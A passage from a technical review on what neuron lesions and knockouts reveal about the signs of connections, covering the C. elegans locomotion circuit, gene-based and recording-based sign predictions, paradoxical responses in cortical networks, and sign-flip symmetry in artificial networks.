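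The tenfold figure overstates the evidence for inhibition, because they kept the outside inputs at values that suited an all-inhibitory circuit. When they made every connection excitatory, including this one, the score rose only about threefold. One of the two mixed runs also made this connection excitatory, along with six others, and its score of 10.42 is about twice the best. That is a better fit than three of the all-inhibitory runs achieved, even though the search may have stopped before finding the best mixed circuit. A doubled score is still a much worse fit, so the model does fit better with inhibition here, but the advantage is far smaller when other parts of the circuit can change too.

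### Recordings from AVA's targets

*Antidromic-rectifying gap junctions amplify chemical transmission at functionally mixed electrical-chemical synapses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this connection by recording with electrodes from VA5, one of the A-type motor neurons that drive backward movement. Currents arrived in VA5 singly and in bursts, most of which lasted 5 to 15 seconds. Silencing AVA eliminated the bursts and nearly all the slow currents. Reducing AVA's ability to release acetylcholine had a similar effect, so AVA signals to VA5 with acetylcholine.

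Liu and colleagues describe this signal as excitatory, but the currents alone do not establish that. The team held VA5 at −60 mV. Three of the same researchers give −6 mV as the voltage at which chloride stops flowing in such recordings (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2020, *GABAergic motor neurons bias locomotor decision-making in C. elegans*). At −60 mV, excitatory and inhibitory channels would therefore both produce inward currents that look alike.

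The behavioural evidence is more convincing. Worms backed up much less after a touch on the head if AVA had trouble releasing acetylcholine, or if the A-type motor neurons had too little of the acetylcholine receptor LGC-46. Each change affects other signals, but both weaken the synapse from AVA to the A-type motor neurons. If that synapse mainly inhibited backward movement, weakening it should not have reduced backing up so much. The bursts in VA5 also coincided with activity in nearby muscles, as one would expect if the bursts excited VA5, which excites muscle.

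The team then tested the gap junctions between the two cells. Injecting current into VA5 changed AVA's voltage considerably, while injecting current into AVA barely affected VA5. These gap junctions therefore carry current from the motor neuron to AVA but not the other way. Both lesion models assumed that the junctions carry current equally well in both directions. In the 2013 model, this assumption allowed AVA to excite the backward motor neurons even though its synapses were inhibitory.

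Without that route, inhibitory synapses are hard to reconcile with the effect of activating AVA. In a control experiment, Randi and colleagues shone light on 11 worms with a light-sensitive protein in AVA, and these worms began more reversals than eight normal worms under the same light. AVA must somehow promote backward movement. It could act partly through other neurons, but its many chemical synapses onto the A-type motor neurons are the obvious candidate. Overall, the evidence that this connection is excitatory is strong, though Liu and colleagues did not measure its sign directly.

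Studies disagree about whether the gap junctions help or restrain AVA. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier study of worms without UNC-7, a protein that these junctions need. AVA was overactive in those worms, and restoring the junctions favoured forward movement. The earlier researchers concluded that the junctions hold AVA back by draining excitatory current into the motor neurons. Liu and colleagues found instead that reducing UNC-7 only in AVA weakened both the bursts in VA5 and the worm's backward movement. They point out that worms without any UNC-7 also grow abnormal gap junctions between AVA and the forward motor neurons, which may have complicated the earlier result. Neither view requires AVA's chemical synapses to be inhibitory.

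The forward circuit has a similar problem. In *Locomotion modulates olfactory learning through proprioception in C. elegans* (2023), Zhan, Chen and colleagues recorded from AVB and the forward motor neurons and found that current flows mostly from the motor neurons to AVB. The lesion models relied on current flowing the other way, because AVB has almost no chemical contacts onto these motor neurons. The recordings therefore leave it unclear how AVB makes the worm move forward, although Zhan and colleagues still say it does so through the gap junctions.

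### What kind of receptor is LGC-46?

Rakowski and Karbowski cited the recordings from VA5 to support their fit. Liu and colleagues had identified LGC-46 as a key part of the receptor in the motor neurons, and Rakowski and Karbowski counted LGC-46 among the acetylcholine receptors that let in chloride. They therefore called the connection "presumably inhibitory", although the paper they cited called it excitatory.

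Later work makes their interpretation less likely without ruling it out. Zhan and colleagues list the *lgc-46* gene among possible chloride channels, but add that LGC-46 may form channels for positive ions in motor neurons. Liu, Chen and Wang also found it in a different class of motor neuron, where the currents fade more than 30 times faster than in VA5. They suggest that LGC-46 combines with different partner proteins in the two cell types. If so, knowing the gene may not be enough to predict what the finished receptor does. Fenyves and colleagues left *lgc-46* out of their sign predictions because other evidence placed the protein on the sending side of synapses.

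A direct test would hold the motor neuron at a voltage where the two kinds of channel give different currents. Zhan and colleagues did this for another connection in the circuit, from AVB to AVA. They held AVA at 0 mV and used a low-chloride solution in the electrode, so that an open chloride channel would produce an outward current. Activating AVB with light produced a strong outward current in AVA. The current was absent in worms without the receptor ACC-2 and returned when the team restored ACC-2 in AVA alone. Reducing ACC-2 in otherwise normal worms also made AVA and AVB less likely to be active at opposite times.

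This is good evidence that AVB inhibits AVA, as Rakowski and Karbowski's fit predicts. They also proposed that AVA inhibits AVB, but activating AVA produced no inhibitory current in AVB. The wiring diagram has only six synapses from AVA to AVB, compared with 33 from AVB to AVA, so any inhibition may have been too weak to detect.

The success with AVB is weak evidence that the method can separate excitatory from inhibitory connections, because a fit that labels every connection inhibitory will be right about all the inhibitory ones. Such a fit can be wrong only about excitatory connections, and the connection from AVA to the backward motor neurons is probably excitatory.

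### Predicting signs from genes

Fenyves and colleagues used gene expression, rather than lesions or behaviour, to predict signs for 73% of the worm's chemical synapses: 9,070 excitatory, 2,580 inhibitory and 3,413 "complex", meaning that the receiving neuron expresses genes for both kinds of receptor. They compared these predictions with Rakowski and Karbowski's fit and found that the signs matched for 456 of 652 synapses (70%) but only 53% of connections, so matches were more common among connections with many synapses.

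Since the fit made every connection it tested inhibitory, agreement should mean that the genes also predicted inhibition. Only 17% of the synapses with a prediction across the whole worm are inhibitory, so 70% is strikingly high. This supports the broad claim that the circuit relies heavily on inhibition, but is less helpful for individual connections, where 53% is close to chance if there were only two possible answers. The comparison also can't settle the argument about LGC-46, because Fenyves and colleagues had excluded that gene.

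In *Computational Inference of Synaptic Polarities in Neuronal Networks*, Harris, Wytock and Kovács (2022) tried to assign signs to the complex connections by counting receptor genes. If more of the matching genes are excitatory than inhibitory, their method labels the connection excitatory. For example, it labels the connection from the sensory neuron AWC to RIA excitatory because four of the matching genes are excitatory and one is inhibitory. This gave a sign to 356 of 471 complex connections. However, the number of genes need not match the number of working receptors at a synapse, or how much current they pass. Harris and colleagues also report a second method with 95% precision, but they measured that precision largely against the signs produced by counting genes. The figure therefore mostly measures agreement between two sets of predictions, neither of which had been checked against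 recordings for those connections.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues took a more direct approach, activating single neurons in 113 worms and measuring calcium in the others. They covered 23,433 pairs, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Responses in 1,310 pairs were consistent enough to pass their statistical test, and 11% of these were inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, because inhibiting a neuron that is already quiet may not produce a visible drop in calcium.

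The measured responses matched the wiring diagram poorly. The team built a simulation from the connectome, with signs taken from gene expression, and its predictions were worse than assigning every pair of neurons the average response. When the team then fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, without adding connections, the match improved but remained poor.

This second result matters for the lesion studies because it suggests that wrong signs are not the whole explanation. If no choice of signs and strengths reproduces the responses to direct stimulation, the model must be missing something else. One candidate is signalling outside the wiring, in which neurons release peptides and other chemicals that drift to distant cells. Responses matched the wiring somewhat better in mutants that lack much of this signalling, and the team found 53 pairs of neurons whose responses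 seemed to depend on it entirely. Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's other assumptions, or from the worms, which the researchers had immobilised and which came from a strain much less active than normal.

A response in this atlas can also have a different sign from the synapse between the two neurons. For instance, activating AVE raises activity in AVA, while Rakowski and Karbowski inferred that the synapses from AVE to AVA are inhibitory. Both can be true because the two cells also share gap junctions. If the gap junctions raised AVA's activity by 3 units and the chemical synapses lowered it by 1, AVA's activity would rise by 2 even though the synapses are inhibitory. Signals can also travel through other neurons, and the pairs with significant responses were on average 2.1 steps apart in the wiring. For some pairs, the sign of the response varied between trials or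 animals.

One could in principle infer the direct connections from these total responses, but Randi and colleagues suggest that this might need cleaner data than theirs. The atlas also covers only the head, so it does not test most of AVA's synapses onto the motor neurons along the body.

### Inferring signs from ongoing activity

A third approach uses recordings of whole brains without stimulating any particular neuron. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young modelled 15 neurons involved in forward and backward movement, with recorded activity from 112 others as input. The calcium level *x*ᵢ of each modelled neuron follows

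τ d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*(*x*ᵢ) + β Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ max(0, *x*ⱼ).

The function *f* describes how the neuron behaves on its own, and τ sets the speed of the changes. The second term is the current through gap junctions, whose strengths *W*ᵢⱼ come from the connectome. The last term is the input through chemical synapses, so the sign of *A*ᵢⱼ is the sign of the connection from *j* to *i*. Morrison and Young estimated these values by linear regression in 22 recordings and averaged the results.

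Their signs differ substantially from those of the lesion fit. The forward neurons AVB and RIB inhibit the backward neurons AVE and AIB, but the backward neurons mostly excite one another. This mutual excitation is expected of neurons that tend to be active together, and it broadly agrees with the predictions from gene expression.

Still, shared activity also makes regression difficult. If two neurons almost always rise and fall together, the data contain little information about which of them is driving a third. Some neurons were also missing from some recordings, and Morrison and Young filled the gaps with the activity of closely correlated partners. They also subtract a gap-junction term before estimating the synapses. If that term is too large or too small, the regression can give the wrong synaptic signs.

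The table compares the methods on five connections. RIM, which appears in two of them, was not in the lesion circuit.

| Connection | Lesion fit of 2017 | Recording or stimulation | Other predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVB to AVA | Inhibitory | Inhibitory, through ACC-2 | |
| AVA to backward motor neurons | Inhibitory | Probably excitatory | |
| AVE to AVA | Inhibitory | Excitatory overall, including gap junctions | |
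| RIM to AVB | | Inhibitory, through tyramine | Excitatory from genes |
| RIM to AVA | | | Excitatory from genes, inhibitory from regression |

The disagreement about RIM and AVB probably arose because Fenyves and colleagues considered only glutamate, acetylcholine and GABA, while RIM also releases tyramine. When Zhan and colleagues applied tyramine to AVB, they recorded an inhibitory current that depended on a tyramine receptor the gene-based method had left out. The method may have given the correct sign for the transmitters it covered but the wrong sign for the connection as a whole.

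Morrison and Young's model switches between forward and backward states much as real worms do, even though its signs conflict with several earlier predictions. They take this as evidence that the switching is very robust. But if circuits with different signs can all switch realistically, realistic switching is weak evidence for any one set of signs. The model's simulated lesions gave mixed results. In real worms, removing AIB lengthens forward movement and makes reversals less frequent, but the model reproduced only the first effect. When Morrison and Young simulated the stimulation experiments, activating forward neurons always inhibited the backward neurons, whereas Randi and colleagues had found both excitation and inhibition.

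### Why the fit got AVA wrong

The lesion data contain some evidence that AVA drives backward movement, since killing AVA shortened the average backward run by 81%. But it shortened forward runs even more, so backward movement made up a larger share of the combined forward and backward time.

Both lesion fits use only this share. To match it, the model has to shift the balance towards backward movement when AVA is missing, which is easier if AVA inhibits the backward motor neurons. A lesion that made backward runs much shorter therefore counted as evidence that AVA suppresses backward movement. Fitting the run lengths themselves would at least have required the model to account for the missing backward movement.

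The voltages in the 2017 model added to the problem because they allow an "inhibitory" synapse to raise the voltage of a resting cell. Inhibitory synapses pull the receiving cell towards −50 mV and excitatory synapses pull it towards 0 mV, while the cell's own leak pulls it towards −60 mV. In the best-fitting circuit, Rakowski and Karbowski report a positive current through AVA's synapses, even though all of them are labelled inhibitory. AVB's synapses therefore raise AVA's voltage in the simulated intact worm, and the model matches the recordings only in the type of channel.

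The same is probably true of the backward motor neurons, whose strongest gap junctions connect them to AVA. If a motor neuron is at −55 mV, an inhibitory synapse pulls it up towards −50 mV, a difference of 5 mV, and an excitatory one pulls it up towards 0 mV, a difference of 55 mV. Changing the label from inhibitory to excitatory would then make the effect 11 times as strong without changing its direction. The fit may have rejected a very strong excitatory connection without testing a moderate one.

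Neurons in the model also release a lot of transmitter at rest. At −60 mV, every neuron except ASH releases 17% of its maximum. With the best-fitting conductances, one excitatory contact from such a neuron would be about as strong as the receiving cell's entire leak and, if nothing else acted on the cell, would raise it from −60 to about −30 mV. AVA's connection to the backward motor neurons is one of the two strongest in the circuit, so making it excitatory would push the model worm backward almost all the time.

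Real worms avoid this because AVA's output varies. Liu and colleagues found that charge entered VA5 six times as fast during bursts as between them. An excitatory AVA can drive reversals during bursts and let the worm move forward between them. The lesion model has no bursts because it gives each neuron one steady voltage for the whole experiment. It also gives every neuron the same leak voltage, whereas Liu and colleagues put AVA's resting voltage near −25 mV and VA5's near −70 mV.

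Missing neurons are another source of error. Liu, Chen and Wang showed that GABA-releasing motor neurons inhibit AVA. Activating them with light cut the slow currents that AVA causes in VA5 by more than 90%. Other motor neurons, including the A-type cells that AVA controls, excite these GABA neurons, so AVA's activity can lead to its own suppression. The seven-neuron model leaves out this loop. Its best fit gives AVA, and no other neuron, an inhibitory outside input, which may partly stand in for the missing inhibition. But that input is constant, so it can't rise and fall with AVA's activity or change when a lesion alters the activity of the neurons that would have produced it.

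### Compensation after a larval lesion

Because Rakowski and colleagues killed neurons in larvae and tested the worms as adults, the surviving neurons had days in which to change their connections, receptors or activity. If they did, the adult worm was no longer a normal circuit with a neuron missing, which is what the model assumes. A sign that fits such a worm may partly describe the compensation. (Some artificial networks also offset an ablation, but within a single run and with their weights unchanged.)

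Worms without UNC-7 grow gap junctions that normal worms lack, between AVA and the forward motor neurons, so a lifelong loss can alter the wiring. But these worms lack the protein throughout the body, and killing one pair of neurons may have different effects. When Liu and colleagues reduced UNC-7 only in AVA, they found no sign of these extra junctions in the forward motor neuron they tested.

They also checked whether the timing of the loss mattered. In one strain, they left UNC-7 intact during most of development and began to destroy it in AVA only at the last larval stage, a day before recording. The bursts in VA5 became much rarer, as they had in worms with a long-term reduction, so developmental compensation does not explain this result. In Sordillo and Bargmann's work on RIM, two days of silencing likewise had much the same effect as brief silencing.

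Neither experiment rules out compensation in the lesion study's worms. A better test would be to kill the same neurons in adults and measure the worms' movement soon afterwards. If the forward fractions matched those from the larval lesions, compensation would be an unlikely cause of the wrong signs. For AVA, though, two other problems with the fit could have caused the error without compensation. The forward fraction hid the loss of backward movement, and the model let current flow through AVA's gap junctions in a direction that the recordings rule out. Repeating the fit with run lengths and one-way gap junctions would show how much each problem contributed, without requiring new lesions.

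## What one knockout says about a unit's sign

Noisy measurements, simplified models and missing neurons may all have contributed to the wrong signs in the worm fits. Even without those problems, a single knockout gives only the sign of a unit's net influence on the output. This is true even in a network where every response is a weighted sum of inputs, the measurements are exact and the surviving units do not adapt.

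### The effect of holding one unit fixed

Let *x* be the activities of all the units, *b* their constant inputs and *W* the weights, where *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*. Once the network has settled,

*x* = *Wx* + *b*, so *x* = *Lb*, with *L* = (*I* − *W*)⁻¹.

*I* is the identity matrix. The entry *L*ᵢⱼ is the change in unit *i*'s settled activity when unit *j* receives one extra unit of input. If signals fade as they circulate, *L* also equals *I* + *W* + *W*² + *W*³ and so on, where each successive power of *W* covers paths with one more connection. A path contributes the product of its weights, so it is excitatory overall if it has an even number of inhibitory connections and inhibitory if the number is odd.

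*Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) uses these equations for systems with feedback. To represent an experiment that fixes one variable, it replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. An ablation that holds unit *k* at a baseline *c* likewise replaces only that unit's equation.

For the rest of the network, this is equivalent to giving unit *k* just enough extra input, *u*, to bring it to *c*. That input changes *k*'s own activity by *uL*ₖₖ, so *u* must equal (*c* − *x*ₖ)/*L*ₖₖ. It changes the output *o* by *uL*ₒₖ. The effect of the ablation is therefore

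change in output = (*c* − *x*ₖ) × *L*ₒₖ / *L*ₖₖ.

The first factor, the distance from the unit's normal activity to the baseline, is the same as in the first section's formula. If this distance is zero, the ablation has no effect, however strong the unit's connections are.

The second factor, *L*ₒₖ/*L*ₖₖ, is the unit's net influence. *L*ₒₖ adds up every path from *k* to the output, including paths that loop back through *k*. *L*ₖₖ adds up only the loops from *k* back to itself, plus 1 for the signal that takes no loop. Dividing by *L*ₖₖ leaves only the paths that never return to *k*. Only these paths matter in an ablation, because a unit held at a fixed value can't respond to its own returning signal.

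Leaving out this division can cause a large error. Sharkey (2017), in *A control analysis perspective on Katz centrality*, calculated how much the total activity of an eight-node network falls when one node is deleted. For each of the two central nodes, an estimate based on small changes gave a fall of 230, but deleting the node lowered the total by 63.7. The two nodes excite each other with a weight of 0.85, so *L*ₖₖ is 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6. Dividing 230 by 3.6 gives about 64. For each of the other six nodes, which are not in any loop, the estimate and the true effect were both 13.3.

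To infer the sign of the net influence from the phenotype (the observed change in output), an experimenter also has to know whether the ablation raised or lowered the unit's activity. This is easy to check in an artificial network. Killing a neuron can only lower its output through chemical synapses, because a dead cell releases no transmitter. The same is not guaranteed for gap junctions, which have no fixed sign.

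### Two excitatory connections and a rise in output

Take the circuit of P, Q and R from the first section, rename the units A, B and output, and give the output a constant input, or bias, of 3. A excites B with weight 2 and the output with weight 1, while B inhibits the output with weight 1. When A's activity is 1, B's is 2, and

output = 3 + 1 − 2 = 2.

Without A, B falls to 0 and the output rises from 2 to 3. The formula gives the same increase. A's net influence is −1, as P's was, and the ablation lowers A by 1, so the output changes by (−1) × (−1) = +1.

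The knockout takes away one unit of direct excitation, but it also silences B, which was subtracting two. Neuroscientists call this kind of release from inhibition *disinhibition*. Removing B alone raises the output to 4, so single knockouts make A and B both look inhibitory, although only B is. (The next section considers what happens when both are missing.)

Removing A while holding B at its normal value of 2 would isolate A's direct effect, and the output would fall by 1, to 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. In *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012), Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer give the general rule that the measured effect is certain to equal the direct effect when the experimenter controls every variable except the target. This is simple in software, but in an animal it would mean controlling every neuron that might carry the signal by another route.

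Paths of opposite sign can also cancel, so that removing a unit has no visible effect. If A excited B with weight 1 instead of 2, removing A would leave the output at 3. In *Built to Last*, Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018) suggest that cancellation protects the moth's sense of smell from injury, because losing inhibition offsets the loss of excitation. In their simulation, excitatory and inhibitory neurons carry odour signals side by side between two brain regions. When they damaged this pathway, moths with more inhibitory neurons kept a stronger response. After retraining, moths with no inhibitory neurons in the pathway recovered fully from damage of up to about 8%, and moths with seven in each odour-processing cluster recovered fully from up to about 30%.

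A knockout with no effect has at least three possible explanations: the unit has no path to the output, its effects along different paths cancel, or its activity was already at the baseline.

### When the phenotype gives the sign of a connection

We can safely infer a unit's sign from one knockout if the unit's only path to the output is a direct connection. If its only path runs through other units, the phenotype gives only the product of the signs along that path, as with the path through Q in the first section.

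The inference is also safe if there are several paths and they all have the same sign. If B excited the output in the example, both of A's paths would be excitatory, and removing A would lower the output. But an experimenter must already know something about the signs to know that the paths have the same one. A connectome without signs can show that two paths exist, but not whether their signs match.

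The inference can still hold when the paths disagree, as long as the direct connection is stronger than all the indirect paths put together:

|direct weight| > sum of |indirect paths|.

The vertical bars mean that signs are ignored. This condition is more useful for a circuit like the worm's because an experimenter can check it from connection strengths alone. In the example, the direct connection has strength 1 and the indirect path has strength 2, so the experimenter knows before removing A that the result could mislead. If the direct connection had strength 3, the net influence would be either 5 or 1 in size, and its sign would match the direct connection's either way. In the worm, the experimenter would have to estimate strengths from contact counts, so the check would be approximate.

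Even a correct inference applies to only one connection, and it gives the unit's sign only if all the unit's connections agree.

### The same knockout in different states

So far, we have assumed that each unit's response is proportional to its input. Most neurons and artificial units respond along a curve, so a small extra input may have a large effect in one state and none in another. For small changes, the formula still works if each weight is multiplied by the slope of the receiving unit's curve at its current activity. But the slopes change with the state, and a knockout is often a large change, so the formula may not predict its effect accurately.

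Suppose B responds only when its input from A exceeds a threshold of 1.5, so that B = max(0, 2A − 1.5). The other connections stay the same, and the output without A is again 3.

| Activity of A | Activity of B | Output | Change when A is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

Knocking out A lowers the output when A is weakly active and raises it when A is strongly active, even though the weights are the same in both cases. Reducing A slightly can also have the opposite effect to removing it completely. If A falls from 1 to 0.9, B falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the output rises from 3.5 to 3.6. If A falls from 1 to 0, the output drops from 3.5 to 3.

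Real circuits have this property too. Using a model of the cortex, Bos, Miehl and colleagues (2025) found in *Untangling stability and gain modulation in cortical circuits with multiple interneuron classes* that the network amplifies its input most when excitatory cells fire fast and one class of inhibitory cells fires slowly, and is most stable under the opposite conditions. A sign inferred from a knockout may therefore hold only for the state the network was in during the measurement. The worm lesion study averaged over several minutes of crawling, which included forward runs, reversals and pauses, so if a neuron's influence changes sign between those states, the average would have mixed its different effects.

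### Inhibitory neurons that fire less when stimulated

Feedback can make inhibitory neurons fire less when they receive extra excitation, which researchers call a *paradoxical response*. This happens in *inhibition-stabilized networks*, where excitatory neurons excite one another so strongly that their activity would grow out of control if inhibition did not rise with it. The extra excitation briefly makes the inhibitory neurons fire more, which suppresses the excitatory neurons. The inhibitory neurons then lose excitation from those cells. If they lose more than the experimenter added, they end up firing less than before.

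A network of two groups is enough to produce this effect. If the excitatory group excites itself with weight 1.5 and excites the inhibitory group with weight 1, and the inhibitory group inhibits the excitatory group with weight 1, then one extra unit of input to the inhibitory group lowers excitatory activity by 2 and inhibitory activity by 1. The added input raises inhibitory activity by 1, but the drop in excitatory activity lowers it by 2.

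An experimenter who compared only the recorded activities would see both groups fall together and might conclude that the inhibitory group excites the excitatory group. Comparing excitatory activity with the input the experimenter added gives the right sign.

Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, found this effect in awake mice. They made all the inhibitory neurons sensitive to blue light, then shone the light on the visual cortex while recording from 167 neurons. To identify the inhibitory ones, they applied drugs that blocked most communication between neurons. With the drugs, 56 neurons fired more under the light, as expected of cells that the light excites directly. Without the drugs, 91% of those 56 neurons initially fired less as the light grew stronger.

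The timing also fits the explanation. The inhibitory neurons' average firing rate rose briefly after the light came on, then fell below its original level after about 13 milliseconds. Under very strong light, the inhibitory neurons fired more again. At that intensity, they suppressed the excitatory neurons so much that the excitatory group was stable without inhibition. The experiment gives unusually clear evidence that direct and total effects can have opposite signs, because the team measured both in the same cells. But it used stimulation, and a complete knockout can't produce a paradoxical rise in the neurons it removes.

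Removing some of the input to inhibitory neurons is closer to a knockout. *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* describes a simulation in which excitatory neurons fired about 5 times a second and inhibitory neurons about 10. Removing all the outside input to the inhibitory neurons raised both rates above 50 times a second.

Cammarata, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral state and stimulus strength regulate the role of somatostatin interneurons*, similarly used a drug in mice to block some of the excitatory receptors on somatostatin cells, a class of inhibitory neuron. In brain slices, the drug cut the excitatory currents in these cells to about 40% of normal. When the mice stood still and watched faint moving stripes, the cells responded less than before, as expected. With high-contrast stripes, their average response did not change significantly, although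 more of the cells responded more strongly. When the mice were running, the drug increased the cells' response to strong stimuli.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the increase to nearby excitatory cells, which were released from inhibition, became more active, and drove the somatostatin cells through receptors the drug had not blocked. In their model, another class of inhibitory neuron can stabilize the cortex when input is weak, but the somatostatin cells are also needed when input is strong. The drug weakened the same kind of connection throughout, but whether it raised or lowered the somatostatin cells' activity depended on the stimulus and the animal's behaviour.

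A mouse experiment on a few cells may also give the opposite result to one on the whole population. Sadeh, Silver and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Role of Inhibition in Stabilizing Neocortical Networks Requires Large-Scale Perturbation* (2017) that the paradoxical response appears when the input to the whole inhibitory population changes, whereas most experiments reach only part of it. When Sanzeni and colleagues stimulated just one class of inhibitory cell, the average response was paradoxical in mice bred to have the light-sensitive protein, but not in mice that received it from a virus. They attribute this difference to the fraction of cells that the light could stimulate.

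The knockout formula can fail in these networks. In the two-group example, *L*ₖₖ for the inhibitory group is −1, because an extra unit of input lowers its activity by 1. If an experimenter holds that group's activity 1 unit below normal, the formula predicts a change in excitatory activity of (−1) × (−2)/(−1) = −2, which suggests that reducing inhibition quietens the excitatory group. But the network never settles into that state. With inhibition fixed at the lower level, excitatory activity grows until something outside the model limits it.

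Wu and Miller (2026) give the general condition in *Inter-regional interactions uncouple within-region inhibition stabilization and paradoxical responses*. If a stable network contains a unit with a negative *L*ₖₖ, the remaining units are unstable when that unit cannot respond. The formula is therefore reliable only if the network still settles after the ablation. Hyttinen and colleagues assume that the network settles after every possible intervention, but acknowledge that many real feedback systems violate this assumption.

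Wu and Miller's main result is that a paradoxical response is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a local circuit needs inhibition to stay stable. Neuroscientists commonly make this inference, and it works for an isolated region, where the response occurs only if the excitatory group's effective self-excitation exceeds 1. But feedback through connected regions can make it fail. In one simulation, self-excitation within the region was only 0.5, and signals returning through a second region contributed about 1.0. The response was paradoxical even though the region's excitatory group was stable by itself. In another simulation, feedback through a second region abolished the paradoxical response of a circuit that did need inhibition.

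A neuron's distance from the manipulation can also affect its response. Watkins de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Optogenetics reveals paradoxical network stabilizations in hippocampal CA1 and CA3*, used light to silence or stimulate neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They found unexpected responses particularly in neurons farther from the light, which researchers rarely consider when they interpret such experiments. Mahrach, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms underlying the response of mouse cortical networks to optogenetic manipulation*, warn that simple box-and-arrow diagrams are of limited use for predicting the results. Even if every arrow is correct, their combined effect depends on connection strengths and feedback that such diagrams usually leave out.

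### Removals that improve performance

Brain damage occasionally improves an ability. In the best-known example, cats lost visual attention after damage to the cortex, and a second lesion, in a midbrain structure called the superior colliculus, reversed the deficit. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* also describes a person who stopped attending to things on the left after damage to the right parietal lobe, until later damage to the left frontal lobe reversed the problem. One proposed explanation is disinhibition, in which the second lesion destroys connections that were suppressing the surviving tissue.

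Healthy people can show a milder version of this effect. According to one model of visual attention, the two halves of the brain inhibit each other, so disrupting one side should free the other. *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans* (Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret, 2006) reviews experiments in which attention improved when magnetic pulses temporarily disrupted brain activity. Long-term reorganization after an injury is an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because the disruption is brief and the people have no brain damage.

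These cases support disinhibition as a general mechanism, but they do not show which connections are inhibitory. Each lesion removes many neurons of different kinds, and an improvement shows only that their combined influence on the measured ability was negative in that state. In the circuit of A and B, if a higher output meant better performance, removing A would improve performance even though A has no inhibitory connections.

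The result also depends on what the experimenter counts as performance. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* cites a study in which 82% of patients with lateral frontal lobe damage solved a type of matchstick puzzle that only 43% of healthy people solved. One possible reason is that brain networks compete, so a region that hinders people on this puzzle may help them with other tasks.

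In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) trained a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They then silenced its neurons one at a time. Silencing either neuron 4 or neuron −5 improved the score, which suggested that both had been hindering the network's performance.

In a second analysis, Fakhar and Hilgetag removed many random combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's average contribution to the score across those combinations. This time a different neuron, −4, had a large negative contribution, and neuron 0 contributed the most, although removing neuron 0 alone had made little difference. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider this ranking more accurate because it includes interactions between neurons. It measures something broader than a single knockout does, but neither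 a neuron's average contribution across damaged networks nor its effect in the intact network shows whether its connections are excitatory or inhibitory.

Neuron 0 also had a connection to itself. Cutting that connection did more damage than cutting any other, but removing the whole neuron, along with that connection and ten others, had almost no effect. The weights were fixed, so the network could not have compensated by learning. Without its self-connection, the neuron probably sent harmful signals to the rest of the network, which stopped when the neuron was removed. An experimenter who only removed the whole neuron would have concluded that it hardly mattered and missed the most important connection in the network.

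## Sign patterns that knockouts cannot separate, and those they can

Removing units in combination yields far more data than removing them one at a time. Ten units allow only ten single knockouts, but 1,023 knockouts if they can be removed in any combination, including singly. In some networks, many sign assignments still give the same output under every one of these knockouts, while in others a single well-chosen double knockout is enough to determine the signs. The difference depends largely on whether a unit's activity can be negative.

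### Reversing a hidden unit

A hidden unit lies between a network's inputs and its outputs. Suppose its response function *f* is odd, meaning that *f*(−*z*) = −*f*(*z*). Examples include the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and any response proportional to its input.

Reversing the signs of unit *i*'s bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights does not change the network's output for any input. The sum that goes into *f* changes sign and, because *f* is odd, so does the activation *h*ᵢ. A unit *k* that received *w*ₖᵢ*h*ᵢ now receives (−*w*ₖᵢ)(−*h*ᵢ), which is the same number, so all the other units behave as before.

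This *sign-flip symmetry* also holds under ablation. Holding the original unit at a baseline *c* sends *w*ₖᵢ*c* to unit *k*. Holding the reversed unit at −*c* sends (−*w*ₖᵢ)(−*c*), which is the same number. The usual procedures produce these matching baselines. Zero is its own negative, and the average of the reversed activations is minus the original average. A value copied from another input, as in activation patching, is also reversed because it comes from another run of the same reversed network. Since each replacement sends the same signals onward, the argument holds for any number of units at once.

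Setting the unit to a value such as 0.5 would separate the two networks, because the unit would then send 0.5*w*ₖᵢ in one and −0.5*w*ₖᵢ in the other. But an experimenter can do this only after deciding which direction of the unit's activity is positive, and in a brain that requires measuring the unit itself.

A network with *n* such hidden units has 2ⁿ versions, because each unit can be reversed or left alone. We get each version by assigning every hidden unit a number *s*ᵢ, −1 if it is reversed and +1 if not, then replacing each weight *w*ᵢⱼ with *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ and each bias *b*ᵢ with *s*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. Inputs and outputs keep *s* = +1. If every hidden unit lies on some path from an input to an output, all 2ⁿ versions have different sign patterns, so twenty units give more than a million patterns. On any path from input to output, each *s*ᵢ appears twice and cancels, so the product of the signs along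 the path is the same in every version. Knockouts can reveal that product, but not which combination of signs produces it.

### What the intact output already determines

Mathematicians have studied how far an intact network's outputs determine its weights. Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for a tanh network with one hidden layer and no superfluous units, the only changes that preserve the output are reordering hidden units and reversing them, which means flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to any number of layers. Their proof treats the input as a complex number, which makes the output infinite at certain points. The pattern of those points determines the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and the size of each weight.

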